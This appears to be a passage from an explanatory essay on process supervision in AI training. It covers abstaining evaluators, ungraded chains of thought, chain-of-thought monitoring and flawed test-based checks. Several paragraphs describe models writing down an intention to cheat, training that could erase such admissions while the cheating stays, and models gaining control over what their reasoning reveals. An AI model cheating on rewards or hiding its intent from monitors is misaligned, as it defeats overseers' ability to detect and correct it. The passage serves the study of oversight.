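Evaluators who know different methods can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, but only if the developer combines their verdicts properly. Suppose five people judge a step that uses 50² − 2², and only one knows the difference-of-squares rule. By majority vote, the step fails four to one. If the four could answer "cannot judge" and had to name a fault before rejecting a step, only the one approval would remain.

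This scheme relies on people recognising what they don't know. The marker who misremembers the rule with a plus sign would confidently reject the step and cite a sign error. The scheme also relies on recruiting at least one person who knows the method.

A trained judge needs an incentive to abstain. Under the all-or-nothing reward that Xiong and colleagues used, guessing would always be at least as good as abstaining. If a correct verdict earned 1, an incorrect one 0, and an abstention 0.7, a judge that maximized expected reward would abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 70%. A developer would have to set the reward for abstaining carefully, because if it were too high, the judge would stop judging hard steps.

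When training a process reward model, the developer can simply leave steps the evaluator abstained on out of the loss, so they don't count as errors. But the trained model will still score similar steps later, based on whatever they resemble in the remaining data. If most abstentions involve methods unfamiliar to the evaluator, the training data will cover those methods least. Sending the steps to a specialist instead of discarding them would fix this.

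Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because every solution needs some reward. If a step that nobody could judge earns 0 and a familiar valid step earns 1, the model learns to avoid the unfamiliar method, just as if the evaluator had rejected it. The developer could instead give unjudged steps the average reward, or score solutions containing them only by their final answers when those can be checked.

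The agreement filter is a limited test of both ideas. It combined two methods with different weaknesses and dropped the cases where they disagreed, which improved the labels overall. Zhang and colleagues did not report separately on unusual valid solutions, so the average improvement does not show whether the labels for these solutions got better or worse.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

A developer can also stop rewarding the reasoning. Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought.

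OpenAI's reason for not grading chains of thought is safety monitoring, not concern about narrow standards. People and programs read chains of thought to look for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that doesn't. If a grader penalised this admission, training could remove it without removing the cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argues that ungraded reasoning may contain information that the model's outputs are rewarded for not displaying, such as an intent to misbehave.

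This is a serious conflict for process supervision. If an evaluator scores each step of the chain of thought, the model learns to write reasoning that the evaluator likes, and the text becomes less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. One way to reduce the conflict is to grade only the solution that the model writes for its readers, as DeepSeek's researchers did with finished proofs, and leave the earlier working ungraded.

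OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen models' reasoning during parts of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including the evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor. This is weak evidence about full process supervision, because nobody designed those graders to judge reasoning quality step by step, and their effect may have been much smaller.

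A model's reasoning can still change when it is hidden from graders. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's ability to control what appears in its chain of thought. They call their measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

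Judging only the final result removes the evaluator's standard for judging steps, but it also removes the information that standard gave about where an error occurred. The feedback then depends entirely on the check of the result.

### When the check on the result is wrong or missing

Most of these corrections use results to make up for what evaluators don't know about methods, so the main objection to them is that results can be misjudged too, for example when a check is too narrow. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check whether a model's changes to the code work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

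OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. But developers most want a reliable signal on hard problems. A test that requires one particular design will fail working code that uses another, just as the marker failed the difference of squares. If Monte Carlo estimation used such a test, every attempt that continued from the rejected design would fail, and each step that led to that design would get the label "incorrect".

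Answer keys also have errors, as the physics questions described earlier showed, and grading against a correct key still accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

These errors are usually easier to find than errors in a standard for judging reasoning steps. Someone can run the rejected code or redo the calculation without first deciding what good programming or physics looks like. OpenAI could identify the flawed tests by checking whether the software did what the problem asked.

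A bigger problem is that some tasks have no exact check. Yang and colleagues note that this is true of creative writing, open-ended questions and many complex tasks for AI agents, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context or distant consequences. Learned judges can score such work, but their scores are only a substitute for the real goal. Developers most want process supervision for these tasks, but Monte Carlo estimation has no correct answers to count, and the prover in *Rewarding Progress* has no success to measure.

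Developers might train an evaluator on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support within mathematics. Their human labels came only from MATH problems, yet the model trained on those labels found errors in the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH problems better than the other two models in the comparison did. Moving from competition mathematics to medicine or law is a much larger step, because the methods change as well as the difficulty.

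Even a few known results could help in those fields if developers used them to audit the evaluator rather than to train the model. A hospital might learn the true diagnosis in only 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose the evaluator marked down an unusual line of reasoning in 20 of those 50, and that reasoning led to the right diagnosis in 18 of the 20. Twenty cases are too few to train a model and cannot prove that the reasoning was sound, but they would give the hospital good reason to ask a specialist who uses that method about it.
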